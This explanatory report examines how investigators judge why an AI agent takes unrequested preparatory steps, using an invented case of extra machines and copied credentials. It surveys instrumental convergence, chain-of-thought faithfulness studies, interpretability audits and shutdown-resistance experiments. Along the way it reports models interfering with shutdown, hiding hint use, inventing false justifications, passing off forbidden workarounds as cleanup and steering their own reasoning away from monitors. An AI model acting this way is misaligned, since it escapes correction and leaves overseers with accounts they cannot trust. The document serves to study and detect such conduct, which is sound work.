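# Stated reasons and interpretability audits as evidence of why an AI agent prepares

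## What motive means here, and what could count as evidence of it

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that works through a task in many steps, such as running commands, opening accounts and reading files. Agents sometimes prepare, which means they take steps nobody asked for that leave them better placed to act later, such as gaining access, resources or information. Much of this is just good work, but some of it could be an agent acquiring power that outlasts its task, and the two can look identical in a log. Investigators can try to tell the two apart by looking at the reasons the agent gives or by carrying out an interpretability audit, a search of the model's internal computations for beliefs, aims or concepts that its words and actions do not show.

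In an invented case, a research group gives an agent a week-long computing job on twenty rented machines, with results due on Friday. On the first evening, the agent reserves ten more machines and saves a second copy of its login credentials in a storage folder that the job does not use. Nobody had asked it to do either thing or told it not to.

One hypothesis is task anticipation. The agent seeks spare machines because machines fail during long jobs, and a spare key because a crash on Wednesday could wipe its working folder and lock it out. The other hypothesis is instrumental power-seeking, which means acquiring or keeping resources, access or influence beyond what the assigned task warrants, because they help with almost any goal. Under this hypothesis, ten machines and a second key would be useful whatever the agent does next, and the end of the job is no reason to give them back.

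The log contains the same two commands either way. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a 2026 Alignment Forum post, states that "Behavior underdetermines motivation", and *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, by Gerson and Aditya, likewise starts from the fact that many motivations could lead to one action. The agent may also have acted out of confusion, for example by misreading its quota or copying a habit from the scripts it learned from. The rest of this section mostly ignores confusion to keep the arithmetic simple, but a real investigator would have to consider it.

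The remedy depends on the agent's motive. If the agent was anticipating trouble, an instruction about spare machines will probably be enough. If it was seeking lasting access, it may look for a way around that instruction, and the group will need a stronger safeguard.

### Three senses of motive

People use "motive" for at least three things, and an investigation can go wrong by finding one and announcing another.

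A stated rationale is any reason a model gives for its conduct, whether in its private reasoning, in a message to a colleague or in reply to a question. In the example, this might be a note that reads "reserving extra capacity in case of node failure".

Motive can also mean the internal state that causes the action, which here is whatever in the model produced the reservation command rather than some other command. This is what most people think they are asking about. It may not be a single state. The *warning shot* post, in a passage credited mostly to the researcher Jack Lindsey, raises the possibility that one circuit drives a behaviour while another represents a negative judgement of that behaviour. The post also says that power-seeking, if it appears, could come from a collection of rules of thumb with no single plan behind it.

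Motive can also mean the pattern of what the agent would do if circumstances changed. For example, it might or might not still reserve spares if machines never failed, or release them on Friday. The *warning shot* post uses something close to this sense, defining motivations as simple factors that help explain a model's behaviour across a variety of contexts. An advantage of this definition is that an investigator can test it without first working out what goes on inside the model. This sense also matters most to the research group, whose practical concern is what happens to the machines and the keys next week.

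### Why a truthful reason can fit both hypotheses

Suppose the agent's note reads "more machines help the task", and the note is faithful, meaning that it states the factor that produced the reservation. The investigator still does not know which hypothesis is true, for a reason given in an argument that predates today's agents by well over a decade.

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain drives, tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His usual example is a chess robot that wants only to win at chess. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), the robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and could use money for books and tutors, so it forms the subgoal of getting more of both. It will also store copies of its data in several places, since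 damage tends to be local. Ten extra machines and a second copy of the credentials are close to a textbook case of this behavior. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) extends the argument to almost any simple goal, with exceptions such as the goal of turning oneself off.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. The thesis holds that some intermediate aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's examples include acquiring resources and, for an agent whose final goal concerns the future, self-preservation.

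Bostrom's most useful example here is in a footnote, where he imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, the agent could use more resources to check repeatedly that it really had made 32, because each check helps the task a little. It would keep checking as long as it lost nothing important by using the resources and had nothing better to do.

"More machines help the task" is true at thirty machines and may still be true at three hundred, so the reason sets no limit on how many an agent takes. An agent engaged in anticipation and one engaged in power-seeking can both give this reason truthfully. The power-seeking agent needs no secret aim, since it may want only to finish the job. The two differ in how much they take relative to the risk and whether they return it, and the note covers neither of these.

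Bostrom states several limits to the argument. Agents that cannot easily acquire resources may find extra ones not worth the effort. He had superintelligent agents mainly in mind, and he warns that knowing an agent's convergent reasons does not make its particular actions easy to predict. He also disliked the word "drive", since nobody has a drive to file a tax return, even though filing helps with nearly everything else a person wants. Philosophers still dispute the thesis itself, and Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* tests it with decision theory. The argument gives investigators a reason to consider the power-seeking hypothesis without assuming that the agent has an exotic goal, but it does not estimate how often present agents seek power.

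All this assumes that the note is faithful, but a note can also be sincere and wrong, as people's explanations of their own choices can be. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) had 52 shoppers pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. The shoppers preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. When asked why, no one mentioned position, and when asked about position directly, almost everyone denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a choice by judging what would plausibly cause it, not by remembering how they made it. In a related experiment, subjects read a job applicant's file and reported what had influenced their opinion of her, while outsiders who had only a list of the factors guessed at the influences. Reports and guesses correlated at between .77 and .99, and the subjects were no more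 accurate than the outsiders. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that some shoppers may have denied the position effect to avoid looking silly, and that people report correctly when the real cause is also the plausible one. A recent philosophical article, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), objects that the sceptics have confused the psychological causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and that only the process is a proper target for introspection. That distinction may rescue introspection, but it does little for an investigator who is looking for the cause.

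Researchers use the term "confabulation" for a plausible account produced without access to the real cause. A language model is trained on many human explanations for keeping spare machines, so it could produce a good one whether or not it had access to what caused it to reserve the machines.

### Where evidence can come from

In September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an assessment of four cybersecurity incidents that describes its methods and the weaknesses of each method. These methods include most of those investigators now use.

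The chain of thought is the text a reasoning model writes for itself before it answers or acts. In the example, it would be the lines just before the reservation command. It is easy to read and often suggests explanations that nobody would have thought of. *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 conference paper on investigating worrying behaviour, uses it to form hypotheses and then tests them by other means, because models do not always write down what influenced them. Experiments with planted hints have measured how often models leave this out.

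A follow-up question is one that the investigator asks the model at a chosen point in a recorded run. Anthropic's researchers cut the transcript off there, insert a message from a human, and sample the reply. They found that "What's going on?" frequently got a different answer from a pointed question about whether the model was connected to the real internet. A comment under the post *Why did my model do that?* suggests a more awkward problem. One could give o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, another model's transcript, tell it that the transcript was its own, and get plenty of strategically deceptive reasoning in return. o3 would then be in the position of Nisbett and Wilson's outside observer, and its reasoning would have no bearing on what it does when it goes through the task itself.

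Activations are the lists of numbers that a model computes, one list at each layer for each piece of text. Audit tools turn them into words or scores, which is attractive because auditors don't have to ask the model anything. But Anthropic warns that its tool for describing activations in prose can itself confabulate. Interpretation would remain a problem even with better tools. An activation that encodes "control over servers" may do so because the agent is aiming at control, or because the sentence it is processing is about servers.

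Resampling means rerunning the model, often many times, from a chosen point in a recorded run to see how often it acts the same way. Saving a second copy of its credentials is a habit if the agent does it in 95 of 100 reruns, and closer to a fluke if it does it in 3. Moving the starting point earlier or later can show which step made the action likely. But each rerun keeps everything before the starting point, so the agent may simply be continuing what it had already begun.

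A counterfactual edit changes one feature of the model's situation to see whether the behaviour depends on it. For example, the investigator might tell the agent that the rental company automatically and immediately replaces failed machines, which removes the agent's reason for wanting spares if it wanted them in case a machine failed.

The *warning shot* post describes a real investigation of this kind. Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model, had a small coding job that it could not finish properly without first clearing many old errors, and in 13% of runs it took a shortcut that violated its instructions. The investigators suspected something like laziness, which would mean fewer shortcuts when there were fewer errors to clear. The shortcut rate did fall smoothly as they removed errors. To test whether the model would try to hide what it had done, they then let it choose how widely a reviewer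 would look. It did not favour the narrow review after taking shortcuts, but they drew no strong conclusion from this because the model might have suspected a test or found the choice confusing.

An edit can easily change more than the group intends. Suppose the group cuts the job from a week to a day to test whether the agent still copies its credentials when it has less of a future to prepare for. But a shorter job is also less likely to crash. If the copying stops, the result fits both hypotheses and doesn't help the group choose between them.

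The chain of thought and follow-up answers give the stated reason, activations bear on the internal cause, and resampling and edits bear on the pattern. Only the first group depends on the model knowing why it acted and reporting it honestly. Even so, Anthropic says it trusts chains of thought and follow-up answers most in practice, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them and the newer methods are sensitive to implementation details. That is a reasonable position about tools, but it is in tension with another passage of the same assessment, in which the company regrets strong early claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

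### How far each observation should move an investigator

Bayes' rule puts a number on how much an observation should change a belief. Write S for power-seeking, A for anticipation and E for what the investigator observes. Then

P(S given E) = P(E given S) × P(S) ÷ [P(E given S) × P(S) + P(E given A) × P(A)]

The strength of the evidence depends on how likely the observation is under one hypothesis compared with the other. All figures below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for real agents.

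Suppose there is a 5% chance that the agent with the extra machines is power-seeking. Some scepticism is fair because the *warning shot* post lists ten alarming behaviours that turned out to have benign explanations, though the examples were selected to make that point and so can't supply a base rate. Suppose also that the agent offers an innocent explanation, which a power-seeking agent would do with probability 0.8 and an anticipating one with probability 0.9. The chance that it is power-seeking then falls from 5% to (0.8 × 0.05) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.95) = 0.04 / 0.895, or about 4.5%.

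| Observation | Probability if power-seeking | Probability if anticipating | Chance of power-seeking afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent explanation | 0.8 | 0.9 | about 4.5% |
| Incriminating statement | 0.2 | 0.002 | about 84% |
| Audit raises an alarm | 0.8 | 0.05 | about 46% |
| Audit finds nothing | 0.2 | 0.95 | about 1% |

The innocent explanation is close to worthless for telling the two sorts of agent apart, because both would give it, many of them truthfully.

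On these figures, a power-seeking agent is a hundred times more likely than an innocent one to make an incriminating statement, such as "I'll keep these after Friday, they could be useful for anything". The statement is strong evidence almost entirely because of the assumption that an innocent agent would make one with a probability of only 0.002. If a leading question got 2% of innocent agents to say such a thing, the probability that the agent is power-seeking would drop from 84% to about 34%. An investigator who has a confession should therefore want to know how it came about.

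The audit figures are based on the assumption that the tool catches 80% of power-seeking agents and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If 50 of a thousand agents are power-seeking, the audit flags 40 of them and 47 or 48 of the other 950, so a flagged agent has a slightly less than even chance of being power-seeking. A clean result is more informative than the agent's own reassurance, but only if the 80% figure is right. If the tool catches only 20%, a clean result lowers the estimated chance that an agent is power-seeking from 5% to about 4.2%, which is hardly more informative than asking the agent.

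These rates are the weakest part of the exercise. Measuring how often an audit catches power-seeking agents requires agents whose motives are already known, and *Model Incrimination* concedes that researchers have no such ground truth about why a model acts. The nearest substitute is to plant a hidden objective in a model and see whether others can find it. An investigator can learn about planted objectives this way, but perhaps less about ones that developed on their own.

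The last difficulty is combining evidence from two alarms. The rule can be applied twice only if the two readings are independent once the hypothesis is fixed, so among innocent agents, a false alarm on one must not make a false alarm on the other more likely. The first alarm would then raise the estimate from 5% to 46%, and the second would raise it to about 93%.

Readings drawn from the same text usually fail this condition. Suppose the agent's chain of thought contains the words "hold on to these, they may come in handy". A human reader flags the line, and so does a second model that the group uses as a monitor. An audit tool, applied to the activations the model computed while processing that line, returns a description about retaining control. All three alarms depend on the same sentence, so if it was a stock phrase from an innocent agent, all three are wrong. As a rough example with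 two of the alarms, suppose that after a first false alarm the second reading repeats the mistake half the time instead of 5% of the time, and that after a correct alarm it agrees 90% of the time. The second alarm then raises the estimate from 46% to about 60%, well short of 93%. If the second reading always repeats the first, the estimate stays at 46%. Reassuring results need the same discount, since one persuasive, innocent-sounding paragraph can satisfy several readers at once.

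Anthropic treats agreement between two of its interpretability tools as meaningful evidence that a concept was present in the activations. This agreement is sound protection against one tool making things up, but weaker protection against the server problem, because both tools would pick up the topic of the text equally well. The *warning shot* post asks for lines of evidence that do not share confounds, and *Model Incrimination* relies on separate experiments that converge. For the agent with the thirty machines, that would mean starting a new run in which the suspicious phrase never appears, letting the job finish two days early, and seeing whether the agent gives the machines back.

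## Experiments on whether models mention the hints they used

Nobody knows for certain why the agent in the example reserved extra machines, so nobody can say whether its explanation is right. Researchers get around this problem by adding a hint to a question. If the hint changes a model's answer, they know one cause that a faithful explanation should mention.

In 2025, Anthropic ran such a test on two reasoning models, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. The researchers asked a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint that pointed to one of the options, sometimes deliberately a wrong one. When the model used the hint, they checked whether it said so in its chain of thought. In one example, Claude first answered D, then switched to C when made-up metadata attached to the question gave C as the answer, but it never mentioned the metadata in its reasoning.

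Claude mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1 39%, averaged over all types of hint. Some hints were innocuous, such as a line saying that a Stanford professor favoured option A. Others were more worrying, such as a message saying that the model had gained unauthorized access to the system, giving it the answer, and leaving it to decide whether to use it. For the group of hints that included this message, Claude's rate was higher than its average, at 41%, and R1's was lower, at 19%. These results therefore don't support a general rule that models hide whatever looks bad.

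Results differ even more between narrower types of hint. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, an August 2025 study by a nonprofit that tests AI systems, cites Anthropic's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet of 60% on a hint that invites the model to agree with an expert and 0% on one that imitates leaked grading code. METR found that small changes in how it presented the hints affected the results, so the 0% doesn't reliably describe how Claude treats grading code.

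METR also found a flaw in the first version of the test, which Anthropic had published with the model. A model that changes its answer may have guessed again without using the hint, in which case it has no hint use to mention. METR asked Claude 198 hard science questions twice without hints, and Claude corrected 16 of the 52 answers it had got wrong the first time. Anthropic's follow-up work accounts for guessing with equal probability among all the options, but not for guessing between the two or three that remain after the model has ruled out the rest.

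Anthropic found that the unfaithful chains of thought were on average substantially longer than the faithful ones, which suggests that the models weren't leaving out the hints to be brief. More training didn't solve the problem either. The researchers trained an earlier snapshot of Claude on hard maths and coding problems, hoping that it would rely more on its written reasoning and so report more of what influenced it. Mentions of the hint rose by a relative 63% on one set of questions before levelling off at 28%, and by a relative 41% on another before levelling off at 20%.

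Another Anthropic experiment is more relevant to motive. The researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to choose those answers in over 99% of cases, but in most test settings they disclosed using the hint in their chains of thought less than 2% of the time. They often made up a justification for the wrong answer instead. Anthropic gives the example of a medical question about what raises the risk of cancer. The hint points to fish rather than obesity, and the model argues at length for fish. A reader who didn't know about the hint would see a mistaken argument and no sign that the model had been rewarded for following hints. Because the reward depended on the answer, the models had nothing to gain by disclosing the hint. The experiment doesn't settle whether they were concealing its influence or couldn't detect it.

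These results come from quiz questions and from models that are now well over a year old. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a related test on a much stronger model. Researchers change something in the prompt, and a second model reads the chain of thought and judges whether the change influenced the answer. On a set called Health Queries: Patient Opinion, the change shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave what looked like an independent rationale. Yet Astra's final answers on that set cited the change more often than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone who read only the chain of thought would have missed an influence that the final answer disclosed. On some coding tasks, Astra also tended to describe a forbidden workaround as ordinary code cleanup, while Sol more explicitly described it as bypassing the constraint. OpenAI does not think this was necessarily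 deliberate. Its scores measure how well the second model judges influence, so they can't be compared with Anthropic's 25%.

### Influence without mention

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to treating every omission as a failure of faithfulness. Their title is a response to *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), which estimates that 244 of 1,000 papers using chains of thought also treated them as a way to make models interpretable, and challenges that assumption. Zaman and Srivastava reply that a chain of thought condenses a computation spread across a whole network into a few lines of prose, so it has to leave things out and can be incomplete without being false.

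They first reproduced the usual result. When a hint changed the answer of one of three small open models, the explanation failed to mention the hint at least 80% of the time. They then ran two other tests on the same explanations. One replaces the whole chain of thought with three dots and checks whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the text wasn't contributing to the answer. In many settings, the answer changed for more than 20% of the supposedly unfaithful explanations, and for one model with one type of hint, it changed for 60%. The other test makes the model unlearn a single step of its reasoning. For Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, at least half of the testable explanations contained a step that changed the answer when the model unlearned it.

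An explanation that passes these tests did some work, but an investigator wants to know what pushed the reasoning in that direction. Zaman and Srivastava get closer to this with causal mediation analysis, which splits the effect of a hint into a part that acts on the answer directly and a part that acts through the written reasoning. Let p(question, reasoning) be the probability that the model gives to the hinted answer. Write q for the plain question and q+h for the question with the hint. Write r for the reasoning produced without the hint, and r* for the reasoning produced with the hint but never naming it. Then

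direct effect = average of [p(q+h, r) − p(q, r)]

indirect effect = average of [p(q, r*) − p(q, r)]

The researchers measure the indirect effect by removing the hint but leaving the model the reasoning it wrote under the hint's influence. With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, so the hint had worked partly through text that never mentioned it. Metadata that stated the answer outright mostly acted directly, while a subtler hint, black squares marking the suggested answers, mostly acted through the reasoning. But in Qwen-3-32B, a larger reasoning model, the indirect effect of metadata was negative, which means that the written reasoning made the model less likely to give the hinted answer.

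An agent's preference for having spare machines could work like the professor's hint. It might lead the agent to list six ways a machine can fail and no reasons to manage with twenty. Every item could be true, and the list could actually cause the agent to make the reservation. This would be biased reasoning, which means reading evidence selectively to support carrying on, and the preference would not appear in the text. Mediation analysis wouldn't find the preference, because the method begins by removing a cause the researcher already knows about.

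Zaman and Srivastava also sampled 128 explanations for each question and estimated the chance that at least one in k of them would mention the hint. With the professor's hint, this chance came close to 90% at k = 16 for Google's gemma-3-4b-it but stayed below 50% for the other two small models. With the other types of hint, it hardly rose for any of the three. They interpret the rise as a sign that the hint was shaping the reasoning all along but was only sometimes mentioned. However, a model that leaves the hint out about seven times in eight could also come close to 90%. If each explanation independently mentions the hint with probability 0.13, the chance of at least one mention in sixteen is 1 − 0.87^16, or about 89%. Zaman and Srivastava argue that if the mentions were just occasional luck, the chance would have risen with every type of hint, but a mention rate close to zero would also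 look flat over sixteen samples.

The counts of mentions are also unreliable. The researchers used a language model to judge whether an explanation mentioned the hint, and they report that this judge had a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%. Most of the mentions it reported were wrong, and it missed most of the real ones. The researchers reran the three-dots and unlearning tests using only explanations that contained none of the hint's words, and the findings held. That check doesn't cover the sampling result, from which an investigator can conclude only that a reason missing from one log may appear in a rerun.

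### Reasoning that a task requires

Anthropic acknowledges that its questions were not hard enough to require a chain of thought. A model can take in "the answer is A" in a single pass through its network, so it doesn't need to write about the hint. METR therefore replaced the multiple-choice questions with 199 hard maths problems whose answers are whole numbers, which makes lucky guesses impractical, and gave each model only problems it had failed in all ten attempts. METR also wrote 131 clues, ranging from plain statements of the answer to small puzzles. One is a programmer's note that gives the answer as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a Latin phrase. METR classed a clue as requiring written reasoning if a model that had to answer immediately was correct no more than 1% of the time.

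In 21,272 runs with clues of this kind, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied the same question in parallel on different models, and METR describes many of their findings as similar to its own.

METR's figure depends on a generous standard that it calls relaxed faithfulness. An explanation passes if it either acknowledges the clue or shows every major step of the reasoning. In METR's toy example, a model claims to have seen in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 to 16 and answers 23. This passes because the explanation shows all the arithmetic, even though the dream is made up. When METR applied a strict standard that required models to acknowledge the clue, it found that they were not reliably faithful even when the clues were complex.

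A chain of thought may also leave out why an agent prepares. To get ten more machines, the agent has to look up its quota, compare prices and write the request, and its chain of thought will probably show all of this. But the agent may not need to work out why it wants them. METR warns that written reasoning may be a poor guide to simple behaviour, such as telling users what they want to hear or letting an applicant's membership of a protected group affect a hiring decision. A preference for having more of everything could be just as simple. By contrast, an agent that meant to keep the machines secretly after Friday would have to work out who might notice and what to tell them, and on METR's argument this reasoning would be likely to appear in its chain of thought.

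METR also tested whether an unfaithful chain of thought can still reveal that a model used a clue. The researchers gave o3 each problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue, and asked it to judge whether the model had used one. It correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and 96.2% of those that didn't. The detection rate was still about 99% for clues so simple that the models never needed written reasoning to understand them. The conditions were favourable, though. METR had told the models to use the clues, because without special prompting Claude ignored many of them more than 85% of the time. The runs with and without clues also came from different sorts of prompt and from problems of different difficulty, and a real monitor would not have those differences to help it.

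These figures give a rough idea of how much an innocent-looking chain of thought should reassure the research group. Assume again that there is a 5% chance that the agent is power-seeking, and that an innocent agent never writes anything incriminating. If a power-seeking agent reveals its motive 25% of the time, which is how often Claude mentioned hints, an innocent-looking chain of thought lowers the estimate from 5% to about 3.8%. If it reveals its motive 99% of the time, close to METR's detection rate, the estimate falls to about 0.05%. Nobody has measured either rate for motives, but 25% is the safer assumption for a motive that the agent can act on without a plan.

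*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used activations from nine open models to estimate when each model had settled on its final answer, and compared this with when the answer first appeared in writing. The two agreed on only 61.9% of reasoning steps. Of the mismatches detected, 58% occurred after the model seemed to have settled, while it was still producing text that looked like deliberation. Replacing this text left accuracy almost unchanged. Li and colleagues also found that written reasoning tended to help most in the settings where it agreed least with the internal answer, which seems to conflict with METR's argument. The findings may be compatible, because METR asked whether the necessary steps appear at all, while Li and colleagues asked when the answer became fixed. But an investigator reading the agent's reasons for reserving machines can't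 easily tell whether they came before or after the decision.

### How far models can shape their own reasoning

A model that could choose what to put in its chain of thought could also keep a motive out of it. In early 2026 this seemed unlikely. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* tested thirteen models on more than 13,000 tasks, each pairing a benchmark problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. The models complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They often noticed in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction but kept breaking it. Telling them that someone was monitoring them raised compliance only slightly. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, the conference paper on this work, gives the example of reasoning about a genetics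 problem without the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed this sort of instruction 5% of the time.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported a much higher score for GPT-6 Astra, which followed the instruction 60.9% of the time on chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). GPT-5.6 Sol followed it 16.1% of the time, and GPT-5.5 1.7%. OpenAI compares chains of similar length because long ones are harder to control, so Astra's score should be compared with Sol's rather than with the 15.4% in the earlier study. When told to think about anything except the question, Astra wrote about a sunlit desk and a ceramic mug in its reasoning and still answered correctly.

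OpenAI was still looking for the cause when it published these results. It is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the content of the reasoning during training. Astra's control increased during reinforcement learning, whereas OpenAI's earlier study found that such training cut one small model's score by more than a factor of ten.

The tests measure how well a model follows instructions. A model that can leave out a word on request has an ability that would help it leave out a motive, but the tests don't show that it would choose to. Still, an investigator can no longer assume that a model like Astra was unable to edit its own reasoning.

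OpenAI does report that Astra doesn't seem able to hide reasoning inside unrelated text when a task requires that reasoning. A commentary on the model's release, *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, calls this claim unjustified. Even if the claim is right, fewer tasks now require written reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* roughly estimates that, with no chain of thought, Astra can complete half the time a task that would take a person probably around 15 to 40 minutes, with a range from 8 minutes to an hour. Reserving ten machines and copying a set of credentials would take most people less than 15 minutes.

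## Shutdown resistance and the funding email

When a model does something nobody planned, investigators can use a counterfactual edit to test the reason it gives, even though they have no planted hint. In 2025, researchers did this with models that had interfered with their own shutdown.

### A shutdown in the middle of a task

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies how AI systems could escape human control, gave models a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, a message warned that the computer they were running on would shut down, which would leave the series unfinished. o3, then OpenAI's most capable model, interfered with the shutdown in 79 of the first 100 runs. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reports that OpenAI's codex-mini did so in 30 of 100 runs, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 9 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 3.

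Palisade then added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet now complied in every run, but three OpenAI models still sometimes interfered. Grok 3 and two Claude 4 models never interfered, with or without the instruction.

The models may have resisted because they had something like a survival drive. They might have learned in training that staying on helps them reach their goals, or they might have been imitating the many humans and fictional machines that try not to die. Palisade tested this by changing the wording in two ways, with about 1,000 runs for each version. When "allow yourself to be shut down" became "allow the machine to be shut down", o3 resisted less, but the other models didn't. When a warning said that this computer held the only copy of the model, which would "never run again" after a shutdown, every model tested resisted substantially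 more.

The second result is weaker evidence that the models want to survive than it looks. Palisade doubts that they believed such an unrealistic warning. The warning would also give a model that cared only about finishing the problems more reason to resist. After an ordinary shutdown, someone might restart the computer and let the model finish, but a model that never runs again can't.

OpenAI doesn't show users these models' chains of thought, so Palisade asked the models afterwards to repeat their instructions, explain what they had done and say whether they had followed the instructions. Many admitted they hadn't and said they had needed to finish the task. Some gave false accounts. One claimed to have followed a developer's instruction to override the shutdown, when it had been told the opposite. Another wrote that a shutdown would prevent it from completing the task "(and from ever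 running again!)". This nearly repeats Palisade's warning, so if this run included the warning, the model may just have been echoing it.

Palisade tested one of the stated reasons. OpenAI trains its models to put a developer's instructions above a user's. When the instruction to allow shutdown came from the user, models often said they had ignored it because the developer's instructions ranked higher. If that were the real reason, moving the shutdown instruction into the developer's message should have made them more obedient. Instead, they interfered with shutdown more often. Palisade concludes that the explanation was probably a rationalization. Without this test, there would have been little reason to doubt the explanation, because the rule is real and the models' behavior was consistent with it.

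### Conflicting instructions

Some commenters on Palisade's first results suggested that the models were simply confused, because they had been told both to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown that would stop them from finishing. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), by the interpretability researchers Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, tests this in a modified version of Palisade's environment. They ran each version 1,000 times with Gemini 2.5 Pro and counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately asked for the next problem and so let the shutdown happen.

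| Version | Runs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| Advance warning, with an instruction to comply | 84% |
| Instruction that allowing shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| Same instruction, plus a warning that the shutdown will wipe the model and a newer one will replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

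Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted Gemini as non-compliant when it tried to submit its answers early or save its work, which it often did. The 7% compliance rate therefore doesn't mean that Gemini tried to stop the shutdown in the other 93% of runs. Palisade counted only successful interference, so the two sets of rates aren't comparable.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda read Gemini's chain of thought. Whenever it failed to comply despite an advance warning, it wrote that it had to find a way to complete its main task or at least avoid losing its progress. In 89% of these runs, its chain of thought also raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. Without an advance warning, this possibility came up in 33% of the non-compliant runs. In the comments under the post, one of the two compares the model's position to that of an escape room player who finds the key to the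 next door and hears a voice announce that taking it will end the game early. Many players would assume that the announcement was part of the puzzle.

They also tested o3 and o4-mini, another OpenAI model, with both versions of the clarified instruction, and neither model tried to avoid shutdown in 500 runs. Zero in 500 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%, and they acknowledge in the post that the behaviour might reappear in larger samples or a different environment.

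The last row of the table, which bears most directly on motive, shows that all three models complied every time once they had submitted their answers. A desire to survive would give a model as much reason to resist at that point as before, while a desire only to finish the task would give it none. The equivalent test for the agent with thirty rented machines would be to let the job finish and then ask for the machines back.

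The result in the third row is less clear. The new prompt gave shutdown precedence, but it also told the model to keep asking for problems. Rajamanoharan and Nanda had noticed that Gemini sometimes took no action, apparently treating this as the way to accept a shutdown. They counted inaction as non-compliance, so some of the rise from 84% to 100% may have come from telling the model how to comply.

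### Palisade's clearer instructions

While Google DeepMind was preparing its post, Palisade published its own test of the confusion hypothesis. It wrote four versions of the instruction, most of them more emphatic than the one before, and ran each 200 times. The final version said that allowing shutdown should "take priority over literally any other instruction". Clearer wording reduced resistance, but OpenAI's reasoning models still often interfered. When the prompt told codex-mini to allow shutdown "even if you have not completed the task", it interfered in 47% of runs. That is more than its original 30 in 100, but Palisade had since made several small changes to the set-up that raised resistance. The largest was moving the shutdown instruction into the developer's message.

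Google DeepMind tried Palisade's prompts in its own environment and found them less effective than its own. Rajamanoharan and Nanda took this as more evidence that the models are very sensitive to wording. They accept that both sets of results are consistent with a mild preference for survival, but they think the environment is too noisy to measure it. The *warning shot* post later lists the case among benign explanations and describes the behaviour as disappearing once the instructions are clear. That is true of the three models Google DeepMind tested, which did not include codex-mini, but Palisade's results do not support so strong a claim. In February 2026, Palisade reported a similar pattern with a robot controlled by a language model. In simulated trials, explicit instructions to allow shutdown reduced resistance but did not eliminate it.

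A commenter under Google DeepMind's post objects that a model resisting shutdown to finish its maths problems is doing what the instrumental convergence thesis predicts. The model needs only to have a goal and realize that it can't reach it while switched off. A firm instruction may outweigh this reasoning, but that doesn't show that the reasoning was absent.

One of the researchers replied that there are two kinds of convergence. In the narrow kind, shutdown would stop the model from completing its current task, for reasons specific to the situation. In the general kind, training has left the model with a tendency to preserve itself whatever its task. He thought the narrow kind was enough to explain the results, so they were no longer evidence for the general kind. The commenter didn't think the distinction mattered much, because a model that worked out anew in each session that staying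 on was useful would be about as dangerous. The researcher thought it mattered a great deal, because if a model's goal comes from its prompt, a developer can put limits in the same prompt and expect the model to respect them.

The experiments can't settle this disagreement about what to fear, but they do support a narrower conclusion about motive. When the user has said to allow a shutdown, interfering with it to finish a few maths problems goes beyond what the task warrants, so the behaviour is worrying even if the model's only aim is to finish. But there is little sign that these models would keep resisting once they had finished. Another commenter proposed repeating the test on a model given its goal through training instead of instructions, and one of the researchers expected stronger resistance in that case.

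### Reading, then editing

Rajamanoharan and Nanda later advised the researchers Aditya Singh and Gerson Kroiz on investigating other kinds of alarming behaviour. The *warning shot* post calls this work model forensics. It treats a bad action as a mistake if the model didn't realize it was causing harm, and as misalignment if the model knowingly went against the user's intent.

*Model Incrimination*, which appeared at ICML 2026, a major machine learning conference, describes the method as two steps and applies it in six test environments. The investigator first reads the chain of thought to form hypotheses about the motive, and then edits the prompt or the environment in ways that should change behaviour differently depending on which hypothesis is true. The chain of thought need not be faithful for the first step. Other methods, such as follow-up questions and resampling, serve as further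 checks.

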